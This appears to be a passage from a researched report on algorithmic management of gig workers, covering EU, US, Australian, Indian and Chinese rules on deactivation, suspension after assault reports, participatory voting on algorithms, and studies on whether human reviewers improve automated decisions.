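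Workers who stop getting offers are in a less certain position. Article 10 also requires a human decision for anything "of equivalent detriment" to a suspension. If a bad rating cuts a courier's orders by 90% for a month, she has a good argument that this amounts to a suspension. That argument is much harder to make for a 20% cut. She can still ask for an explanation under Article 11, because the Directive covers decisions about access to jobs. She could at least learn from it whether the drop was caused by her rating or by the arrival of 200 new couriers.

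The deadlines in Article 11 may also conflict. The platform has two weeks from the request to answer, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" means the original closure, a courier who asks for a review on day ten could get her answer on day 24, ten days after the correction was due. Getting her account back doesn't replace the income she lost while it was closed. She would have to seek that under Article 18, which gives workers a right to redress, including adequate compensation for damage.

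Article 11 of the Directive doesn't apply to "business users" under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which gives marketplace sellers a right to reasons and a complaint process. Whether a self-employed driver is a business user depends partly on the app, because the regulation covers only what EU law calls information society services. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service instead. In 2020 it ruled that a Romanian app connecting passengers with licensed taxi drivers was an information society service. A taxi driver on an app like the Romanian one may therefore have to rely on the weaker regulation, while a driver whose app organises the whole trip probably keeps the protection of Article 11. Both have the right to a human decision under Article 10.

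### After the deadline

Most workers in the EU can't use these rights yet. In late November 2026, just before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to Human Rights Watch's press release *EU* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) also counted three countries in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* and wrote that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation.

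The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that four countries had implemented the Directive on time. The extra country is Lithuania, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive by then.

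A courier in Germany generally can't sue a private company for breaking a directive that Germany hasn't put into its own law. She can still use the GDPR, which applies directly, and German courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines give governments a reason to act sooner, but the money doesn't go to couriers who have lost their accounts.

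Laws passed late may also be weak. According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, finds the delays unsurprising in countries with elections. But she sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the Directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other parts of labour law. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid ground for lowering the protection platform workers already have, though a government could still lower it for other stated reasons.

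### Seattle and other places

The Directive mostly regulates how a platform decides. It doesn't clearly forbid a person from closing a courier's account because her rating is 4.5, if that person reviews her file and gives her written reasons. Seattle also regulates the grounds for closing an account. Its ordinance, passed in 2023 and in force since January 2025, covers delivery and other app-based workers but not ride-hailing drivers. A company must give workers a written deactivation policy that is reasonably related to the company's safe and efficient operations.

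The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test. One is deactivating a worker solely because of a score based on customers' ratings. Another is acting on a background check or traffic record, except in cases of egregious misconduct or where another law requires it. Egregious misconduct includes endangering a customer's physical safety, but traffic collisions count as egregious only if a courier has caused more than three in three years.

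Uber and Instacart tried to block the ordinance before it took effect. They argued that it compelled speech by making them publish policies whose content the city controlled, and that the phrase "reasonably related" was too vague. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in March 2026 in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*. Two of the three judges held that the ordinance regulates the conduct of closing accounts and that any effect on speech is incidental. Judge Mark Bennett disagreed about speech and would have sent the case back to the lower court, but all three judges found the wording clear enough.

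The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it doesn't settle the whole case. The companies asked the court to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). The city also delayed its labour office's power to fine companies for unwarranted deactivations.

Since July 2025, companies have had to send certain records to Seattle every quarter, according to the city's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page. If those records include every deactivation and its outcome, the city could publish a count of deactivations and reversals. Unlike the Texas survey results, that count wouldn't depend on who responded.

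Workers can have a right to appeal without being employees. In 2022 Washington State passed a law that treats platform drivers as independent contractors but gives them minimum pay, sick leave and a way to appeal suspensions. The law was a compromise between Uber, Lyft and a local branch of the Teamsters union, though the union's national headquarters later rejected it. Since February 2025, eligible platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The Commission can order a platform to restore access, whereas the DSA's dispute bodies can only issue non-binding decisions.

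A 2025 law in the Indian state of Karnataka requires platforms to give workers written reasons and 14 days' notice before terminating them. The notice period gives a worker in a dispute about ratings time to correct the record or look for other jobs, but it would be dangerous after a credible report of violence.

Governments also negotiated over a treaty on platform work at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. Before the ILO's 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *ilo labor treaty should protect all gig workers* (2026) described the negotiations as the first global effort to correct a business model that moves risks and costs onto workers. An ILO treaty binds only countries that ratify it, so a driver's rights would still depend on where she works.

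### When a passenger reports an assault

A passenger reports that her driver groped her at the end of a late trip. The driver denies it, and nobody else was in the car. The platform has to decide within minutes whether to let him pick up another passenger, before anyone can establish what happened.

Suppose a platform receives 100 such reports, each investigation takes five working days, and drivers earn €100 a day. Suppose also that 80 of the drivers did what the passenger reported, and that each of those 80 has a 2% chance of assaulting somebody else if he keeps driving during the investigation. These numbers are invented to compare the options, not to estimate how often reports are true.

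| Response | Lost by the 20 innocent drivers | Paid by the platform | Further assaults expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend at once, without pay | €10,000 | €0 | 0 |
| Suspend at once, with pay | €0 | €50,000 | 0 |
| Take no action until the review ends | €0 | €0 | 1.6 |

Waiting for the review before suspending a worker is very hard to defend. Even if only 20 of the 100 reports were true, waiting would lead to an expected 0.4 further assaults, and few people would accept that to save €50,000. Platforms have the better argument on immediate suspension, because passengers can't protect themselves from a risk that only the company knows about.

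Workers have the better argument on pay during suspensions. An unpaid suspension protects everyone else at the expense of a driver who may have done nothing wrong. He may have rent due, and the passenger who complained may have confused him with another driver or lied to get a refund. If the platform doesn't pay him, it loses only his labour when an investigation is slow. If it had to pay suspended drivers, each extra day for 100 of them would cost it €10,000.

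A platform might object that contractors get paid only for trips, and that €40,000 of the €50,000 would go to drivers who assaulted passengers. It could pay only the drivers it clears, which would cost €10,000 but leave them without pay during the investigation. It could also pay everyone an advance and try to recover the money from those it finds responsible. Human Rights Watch recommends compensation for lost wages when a deactivation was mistaken or the company couldn't adequately substantiate it. If 100 reports came from a million trips, paying all the suspended drivers in full would add five cents to the cost of each trip.

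The European Union requires a human to decide whether to suspend a driver, even in an emergency. A platform therefore needs someone on duty at all hours. That person only has to check that the allegation is serious, that the trip took place and that the report concerns the right driver. Another person can then investigate who is telling the truth by examining the route, any unexplained stop, messages, recordings and earlier reports from unrelated passengers.

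A platform can't give a driver a fair chance to respond to a passenger's safety report and also keep the passenger completely anonymous. He needs to know the date, the trip and the alleged act, not just that there was "a safety report". With those details he could point out, for example, that his brother was in the front seat. But the same details identify the passenger, and he may know where she lives because he drove her home. To protect her, the platform can hide her address in his trip history, block contact through the app and warn her before it tells him.

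Drivers need the same protection from passengers. Uber recorded 24,000 assaults and threats of assault against its drivers between 2017 and 2020, and 16 of the 127 Texas workers reported sexual harassment or assault at work. A platform that suspends drivers after one credible report should do the same to passengers. Otherwise, a driver who orders a violent passenger out of the car may lose his account while the passenger can still book rides.

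Some investigations won't establish what happened. Closing the account permanently could then end an innocent driver's income over an unproven allegation, while restoring it fully could expose later passengers to a risk they don't know about. The platform could instead let him drive again but never match him with the passenger involved, and either record audio during trips or limit him to daytime driving for a few months. He should be able to contest these conditions too, since losing night trips could cost him much of his income if they pay best.

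## Can the people affected help set the rules?

A driver can contest the closure of her account, but she can't appeal against the number that sets how long passengers should wait to even out drivers' earnings. That number determined whether Mara or Theo got the trip in the earlier example. If a platform arranges 200,000 trips a day, and in one in ten the choice between drivers is close enough for the number to determine it, that is 20,000 trips a day, far more than an appeals team could examine. Drivers would probably choose a higher number than passengers would. Neither choice would be a factual mistake that a reviewer could correct, so there is a case for letting both groups help choose the number.

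### How a food charity put its algorithm to a vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer the organisation surplus food, a dispatcher picks a charity to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers handled more than 100 donations each on a busy day and often chose whichever charity was convenient, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but poor areas then receive less because donors tend to be in wealthier ones.

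The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the donors, volunteers, receiving charities and staff. Each participant chose which charity should get a donation in each of 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities. The descriptions gave the travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's poverty, income and access to fresh food, and how much the charity had received lately.

Software then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor by finding the weights that best fit their choices, allowing for some randomness in their answers. Person i's score for charity x is β_i · x, the sum of each factor multiplied by that person's weight for it.

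Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 people who stayed to the end and chose between their two models, ten preferred the one the software had learned. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds on 50 new pairs. Across the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. For one volunteer, the learned model predicted 56%, barely better than chance.

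How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule, but short trips when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model based on the pairs.

### Counting the votes

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a charity one point for each charity ranked below it in each ranking.

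Suppose the three options are a pantry close by, a shelter a little farther away in a poorer area, and a children's club across the city in the poorest area.

| | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Receiving charities | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total, one vote per group | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total, with 46, 19 and 24 votes | 111 | 108 | 48 |

When each group has one vote, the shelter wins because no group ranks it last. The bottom row instead uses the shares of votes that participants in Pittsburgh chose: 46% for staff, 24% for receiving charities and 19% for volunteers. The example leaves out donors, who were given the other 11%. With these shares, the pantry wins, although two of the three groups prefer the shelter.

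Nearly everyone in the study wanted staff to have the most votes, because staff saw the whole operation. Three staff members shared 46 votes and six donors shared 11, so each staff member had more than eight times as much influence as a donor.

Another weakness of the Borda rule is that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. Suppose two slightly worse copies of the pantry are added, and everyone ranks them just below the original. With one vote per group, the pantry now beats the shelter by nine points to eight, because the copies fall between the two in the staff's ranking and widen the pantry's lead there from one point to three. The risk is small for a food charity with a fixed list of recipients, but on a marketplace a seller can add near-identical listings in minutes.

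### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. Under human dispatchers, half of the charities had together received only about 5% of the donations, but the corresponding half received about 20% in the simulation. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These are good results, but they come from a simulation in which no volunteer could refuse a trip. The study compared the system only with human dispatchers and random choice. An engineer working alone might have picked sensible weights that did as well, so the figures don't show that the voting itself improved the allocation.

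The effects on the participants are easier to attribute to the process. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that many didn't. Eight participants came to think better of the organisation. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight staff gave to poverty and food access, though she still considered the algorithm fair. Nearly everyone was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice from the system's top 12 suggestions.

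Involving the people affected in setting the rules would be much harder on a commercial platform. The participants in Pittsburgh volunteered, agreed that food should go to people in need, and had no income at stake. They could also understand eight factors, whereas a marketplace's ranking may use hundreds.

Lee and colleagues think it is almost impossible to benefit from voting dishonestly, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for a seller who always has the lowest price, because that seller would gain in almost every search if price counted for more.

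For large systems, the idea is still mostly a proposal. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests similar voting for AI systems built from many people's contributions, but its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### When the groups want opposite things

A platform could combine everyone's preferred weights into one fixed formula instead of holding a vote on every decision. Averaging the weights is the obvious method, but it can shut out a minority completely. Suppose 60% of voters want cheap items first and give cheapness a weight of +1, while 40% want expensive items first and give it −1. The average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Ranking by 0.2 times cheapness produces the same order as ranking by cheapness alone, so the 40% lose every comparison.

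*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a group with 40% of the votes should, over time, agree with how the shared rule orders at least 40% of pairs of items. The method treats each person's weights as an arrow and chooses the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. If a 60% majority and a 40% minority have arrows pointing in opposite directions, the chosen arrow is 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. The share of pairs on which two arrows agree is 1 minus the angle between them divided by 180, so the majority agrees with the order of 60% of pairs and the minority with 40%. The proof assumes that the items vary equally in every direction.

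The method works less well when two groups want exact opposites, because the new arrow then has to turn towards something else, such as the colour of the packaging. The minority still gets its 40%, but partly through a ranking in which colour counts for more than price, even though neither group cares about colour.

Baharav and colleagues found that five ways of combining people's views, including the Borda rule, treated minorities almost equally well on the Pittsburgh data, because the participants mostly agreed. When they kept only the two factors that divided people most, the methods' results differed clearly. The agreement in Pittsburgh is therefore weak evidence of how a vote between buyers and sellers would go.

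A more basic objection is that voters can choose only among the options on the ballot. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For example, a courier who is asked to choose between orders in 50 pairs, trading off distance against tips, has no way to say that she would rather have an hourly wage.

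*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process that gives people more control over the agenda. Members of a citizens' committee first agreed on the areas of public benefit they wanted to fund, then distributed points among those areas. A funding algorithm used the results to select projects within the budget.

### What EU platforms must discuss with workers

In the EU, workers' representatives have a right to be heard about the rules, but not to vote on them. Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. The procedure comes from a 2002 directive, under which representatives can meet the employer, give an opinion and get a reasoned response, but can't block the decision.

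Representatives can bring in an expert of their choice when they need one to understand the system. The platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. An expert could, for example, run last month's orders through the old and new formulas and show which couriers would have lost work.

The Directive doesn't define "substantial change". Raising the weight of a courier's acceptance rate from 10% to 30% in one step would probably count. A platform that raised it by two percentage points a month for ten months could claim that no single change was substantial. Representatives could guard against this by asking for a rule that adds up changes over a year.

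The larger gap concerns self-employed couriers, whose representatives get some rights to information and review in connection with personal data under Article 15, but no right to consultation under Article 13. The platform therefore has to consult a courier's representatives about the formula only if she counts as a worker. If workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them in writing.

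Unions can ask for more through collective bargaining, which Article 25 requires governments to promote. The European Trade Union Confederation urged unions in a 2025 manual to "negotiate the algorithm", according to Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* (2025).

Unions can also challenge rules in court. In Italy, Deliveroo let couriers with higher scores choose shifts earlier, and lowered the scores of those who missed a booked shift, even if they were ill or on strike. A Bologna court ruled in December 2020 that this was discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had already dropped the system. Courts can strike down such rules, but they usually let the company write the replacements.

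### Couriers and delivery times in China

Chinese delivery companies have changed their algorithms, mostly under pressure from the state, and anyone can check the changes against a published list. One problem was that couriers who ran red lights delivered faster, and the software learned from those trips to predict shorter delivery times for everybody. In *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a local legislator, Shanghai's market regulator reports that the delivery app Ele.me removed trips with traffic violations or implausibly short times from its data. Ele.me also replaced exact delivery times with time windows.

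In the same year, Meituan, another large delivery company, began to log couriers out after 12 hours of deliveries. One courier told Workers' Daily that the limit had stopped him more than 200 times in over a year and that he was now less tired. Couriers lose earnings when the limit stops them, and they disagree about whether the rest is worth it.

In 2026 the government turned consultation into national policy. Guidance in April told platforms to consult worker representatives and submit their algorithms for review, according to Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026). On 13 August, Beijing's market regulator brought Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Purchase together with couriers' representatives, academics and local legislators. The Beijing News lists what the companies agreed to do in the city:

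- stop the clock while a courier waits at a red light;
- assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h for electric bicycles;
- allow more time in bad weather and on difficult roads;
- stop lowering a courier's service score when a slow restaurant makes an order late.

The speed limit had already been in a recommended national standard since December 2025, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), another reply from the Shanghai regulator. The red-light rule went further, but it removes only one of the reasons to break the law, because the app still pays per order. If an order takes 20 minutes, including four at red lights, a courier who runs the lights can finish 3.75 orders an hour instead of three and earn 25% more. Couriers got fairer deadlines, but the companies also agreed to monitor their traffic violations more closely.

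Companies had already carried out some of the commitments they made at these meetings. At a March meeting run by the union of Full Truck Alliance (满帮), a freight platform, drivers complained that the algorithm was a "black box". Huanqiu reports that the company responded by pointing to a new page explaining its rules, which it had put online three days earlier. The company may have created the page because the meeting was coming, but the drivers had no part in deciding what it explained.

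*Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (Zou, 2026) reports that China's official union federation plans to push platforms into collective bargaining over algorithms by 2030. The federation is the only union organisation the law allows, so couriers who think it represents them badly can't form a rival. The Beijing announcement leaves out who chose the couriers' representatives.

### Who gets a seat, and how many votes

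People who use a platform only occasionally are the hardest to represent. Someone who sells two coats a year won't spend an evening discussing ranking weights, while a company with 50 accounts will send a lawyer. Even in Pittsburgh, the people who ate the food had no vote. Charity staff spoke for them because the charities often had no reliable way to contact recipients, and Lee and colleagues thought recipients knew too little about the delivery process.

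A platform could pay randomly selected users to attend, but small groups might still be missing. If occasional sellers make up 2% of users, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none. Reserving seats for them solves this, and consumer organisations could represent buyers. According to The Standard's *China pushes for rectifying involution competition in platform economy*, Beijing's regulator set up its talks as a channel for consumers as well as merchants and workers. But the published account of the August meeting mentions no consumer representative, even though slower deliveries would affect consumers directly.

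Deciding how much each group's votes should count is also hard. A delivery app might have a million customers, 10,000 restaurants and 2,000 couriers. With one vote per person, customers have 98.8% of the votes and can set any delivery time they like. With one vote per group, each courier counts as much as 500 customers. Couriers do have more at stake, since a bad rule can cost a courier a month's rent while it makes a customer wait ten more minutes. But 500 customers who each lose ten minutes a week lose more than 80 hours a week in total.

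There is no formula for this, but some decisions suit a vote better than others. Groups could vote on how to balance delivery time against price, within limits that no majority can change, such as a minimum time per kilometre or a guaranteed share of exposure. The platform's staff shouldn't get 46% of the votes, as staff did in Pittsburgh, because a company's staff answer to an owner who profits from the result.

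### Whether a say matters without a veto

Platforms have a fair argument against giving users a veto. If couriers, restaurants and customers could each block a change, the app would keep its old faults, and fraudsters would have longer to exploit them. But *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeatedly consulting people without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue".

Consultation seems to work when refusing has consequences for the company. In Beijing the companies faced a regulator that could make their business difficult. Meta can reject the Oversight Board's recommendations, but it must do so publicly. A works council with an expert's report on who would lose income is harder to ignore than informal suggestions.

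Giving representatives the power to delay changes would be a reasonable compromise. They could hold up a change to pay or job allocation for 60 days while the platform tested it and published the effect on each group. Urgent fraud and safety fixes would be exempt. The platform would still make the final decision, but there would be a public record that it knew which groups would lose.

### Agreements at other people's expense

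Even if every group on a platform agreed on a rule, it could be unfair to people outside the platform. For example, customers, restaurants and couriers might all prefer a route that takes electric bicycles through a pedestrian street, but the pedestrians have no account on the app and therefore no vote.

People who would like to join a platform are outsiders too. In the earlier example of a delivery district, each courier earned much more per hour when 25 were online than when 40 were. The 25 couriers already there would gain by voting to limit new accounts, which would leave the other 15 with nothing. Similarly, sellers might vote to lower the ranking of anyone who undercuts them. Competition law forbids sellers to fix prices among themselves, and putting the agreement into an algorithm shouldn't exempt them.

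Public authorities therefore have to set some limits before the vote, on matters such as road safety, discrimination and competition. It also helps to have them at the meetings. Beijing's red-light rule benefits pedestrians as well as couriers, but only the officials and legislators at the August meeting had the job of speaking for pedestrians.

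## Do human reviewers make the decisions better?

Even when couriers and customers help choose a rule and the law requires a person to apply it, that person may be poor at noticing the software's mistakes. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that lawmakers have assumed people can notice them without checking whether they can. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including the GDPR. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, while others rely on a person's discretion or on "meaningful" involvement. His criticism concerns human review of individual cases, not systemic oversight.

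There is evidence that people often accept bad advice from software. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. People also make decisions worse by overriding software. Judges in several parts of the US often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training and instructions to verify the software's output don't remove automation bias, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

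Green concludes that requiring a reviewer can make a bad system look safe. Regulators distrust reviewers who almost never disagree with the software, but he points out that more disagreement doesn't help if reviewers usually disagree when the software is right. If software needs constant correction, he would improve it or stop using it. He would also require agencies to show that review works before they adopt an algorithm.

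Most of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and laboratories, and some of it is positive. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that screens reports of child neglect. Green's argument is also weaker for appeals that bring in a new fact. For example, a reviewer can telephone the liquidator to confirm the headphones seller's invoice without knowing how good the classifier is.

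### How review can add mistakes

Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for closure and is wrong about 5% of them. A reviewer examines every flag and overturns 60% of the software's errors and only 4% of its correct decisions, so she seems good at her job.

The software made 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 300 of them, leaving 200. But she also overturns 380 of its 9,500 correct decisions. That makes 580 wrong decisions, 80 more than before her review. The total would have stayed at 500 if she had overturned 300 of the correct decisions, or about 3.2%.

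If the software is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns less than ce/(1 − e) of the software's correct decisions. The table applies this formula to the same reviewer working with better and worse software.

| Software's errors in 10,000 flags | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Wrong decisions after review | Break-even rate |
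| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 396 | 436 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 760 | 6.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 1,120 | 15% |

A platform that improves its software therefore needs better reviewers too, or it should stop asking them to check every flag.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In the 5% case, the reviewer gives 300 honest people their accounts back and lets 380 rule-breakers stay. If wrongly closing an account does twice as much harm as wrongly leaving one open, review reduces total harm from 1,000 units to 780, even though it increases the number of mistakes. Review is worthwhile here as long as a wrongful closure does at least 1.27 times as much harm as wrongly leaving an account open. That is probably true for a courier suspected of taking detours, but not for an account that sends links to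 stolen-password sites.

The reviewer overturns 680 decisions, and 56% of those changes are mistakes. She might seem unusually independent if judged only by how often she disagrees with the software.

### When people and software work together

Experiments can show which row of the table is closest to real life. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average results relative to the spread of individual results, so a g of 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

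People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when participants chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as most moderators do. When participants wrote or created something, people working with AI did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

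One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. Online crowdworkers tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a real job on travel sites. The AI was right 73% of the time, the people 55%, and the people with the AI's help 69%. Adding a person to the AI therefore produced about 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

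A platform should therefore find out whether its reviewers or its software do better on each kind of case. The comparison with "the better of the two" is a somewhat strict test, because the researchers identified the better one after seeing the results, while a platform has to choose in advance. The experiments also varied greatly, so the average is weak evidence about any particular review team.

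Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They combined results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

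For the update, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The update also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably no longer current. But the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results point in the same direction. More capable AI doesn't seem to have made people better at deciding when to overrule it.

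### Errors that reviewers don't see

A reviewer whose small adjustments make decisions worse might still be useful if she prevented serious errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students. The participants used short profiles to predict how American pupils would rank in a maths test. Each participant chose to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers selected estimates that were almost identical for the two sources.

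For 108 participants, the estimate of a pupil's rank counted as their answer. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63% of the time. Their answers were slightly less accurate, missing the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't change the estimate.

Participants corrected the worst estimates less than the better ones. They changed 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. The changes they made were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles for the worst estimates and 11.3 for the others. This makes sense if a pupil with an unremarkable profile did very well, because the participant could see nothing on the screen to suggest that the estimate was too low.

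*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that participants were less likely to adjust estimates from the model than estimates from another person. According to the paper itself, however, participants adjusted both equally often but changed the model's estimates by less.

Guessing a maths score is very different from judging a post, and the participants had no training, feedback or rulebook. But they resemble a moderator who sees only what the classifier saw, and their failure with large errors is a good reason not to rely on such a moderator to stop the classifier's serious mistakes.

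Human reviewers can also fail to prevent discrimination, although preventing it is one of the main reasons EU law gives for requiring them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and most of the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

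A third of the professionals decided without advice from a program. Another third got advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair program's.

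The professionals favoured women when they decided alone. With the fair program this preference disappeared, but bias by nationality remained. With the biased program they favoured men instead. The program's advice could change who got the job even though the professionals often ignored it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that even when the program graded one applicant two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

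This is fairly close to what happens on a hiring platform, and the participants did such work for a living. It is less like moderation, where the reviewer judges one post against a rule. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which participants' choices of whom to interview mirrored the bias in simulated AI advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the larger study, accepts that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

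### Moderators and employers on platforms

*ComplLLM* (2026) tested a task closer to content moderation, in which 232 online participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw a label from one group of earlier raters, and the researchers varied what other help they got. With the label alone, participants were right 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the verdict of a stronger program didn't help (48.2%). Adding short descriptions of cues that the earlier raters tended to miss raised accuracy to 60.9%.

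Platforms could apply this by showing moderators "the speaker is quoting somebody else" instead of "92% likely hate speech". The participants were not professional moderators, and 60.9% is still poor. But each participant judged conversations with all four kinds of help, so differences between people can't explain the gain.

In this experiment, a judgment counted as right if it matched the majority view of a large pool of raters. Real moderators often have no better standard. For example, the first two reviewers of the Pakistani politician's speech disagreed, so specialists had to decide.

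A platform can measure how often moderators agree, but the raw figure is misleading when violations are rare. If 5% of posts break a rule and two moderators each mark a random 5%, they will agree on 90.5% of posts without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two moderators agree on 95% of posts, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

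Low agreement also affects how a platform should handle mistakes. If trained moderators with enough time still split evenly over a joke, the rule is probably unclear, and a third moderator would break the tie without making the rule clearer. High agreement doesn't prove that decisions are accurate, since moderators who share a mistranslated rulebook can agree on the wrong answer.

People may gain more from AI when they write than when they judge. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on Community Notes, a system in which users write notes to add context to posts. Participants drafted a note, then received feedback from GPT-4, a language model, that argued against it, supported it or stayed neutral. The researchers conclude that such feedback can improve notes by representing the views of readers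 with different politics. This fits the earlier finding on creative tasks. The approach also leaves people to decide what to publish. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and better notes don't show that users would rate notes fairly.

On a hiring platform, the person who makes the final decision is often a customer. A fair ranking can give women more exposure, but the customer may still scroll past them. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The study used three real lists of workers, each with seven men and three women. In one list, TaskRabbit had ranked the women eighth, ninth and tenth.

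Each participant picked four workers for a shopping trip, an event and a house move. The lists appeared in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in an order that moved women up to match their 42% share of the site's workers. The researchers also swapped the genders on some lists to see whether men would benefit equally when they were the minority.

The fair order generally led participants to choose more people from the smaller group. It helped most when the women's records were similar to the men's, and less for jobs in which employers had a persistent preference for one gender. It had no effect where employers already chose men and women at equal rates. Some participants followed their own ideas of fairness. They picked from the bottom of the list to give beginners a chance, or knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in the next.

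These participants weren't spending their own money or letting a stranger into their home, so real customers might rely more on experience and reviews. But the experiment gives another reason not to judge a ranking by exposure alone, and a platform that guarantees women 42% of the attention should also check how many of them get hired.

### What helps a reviewer

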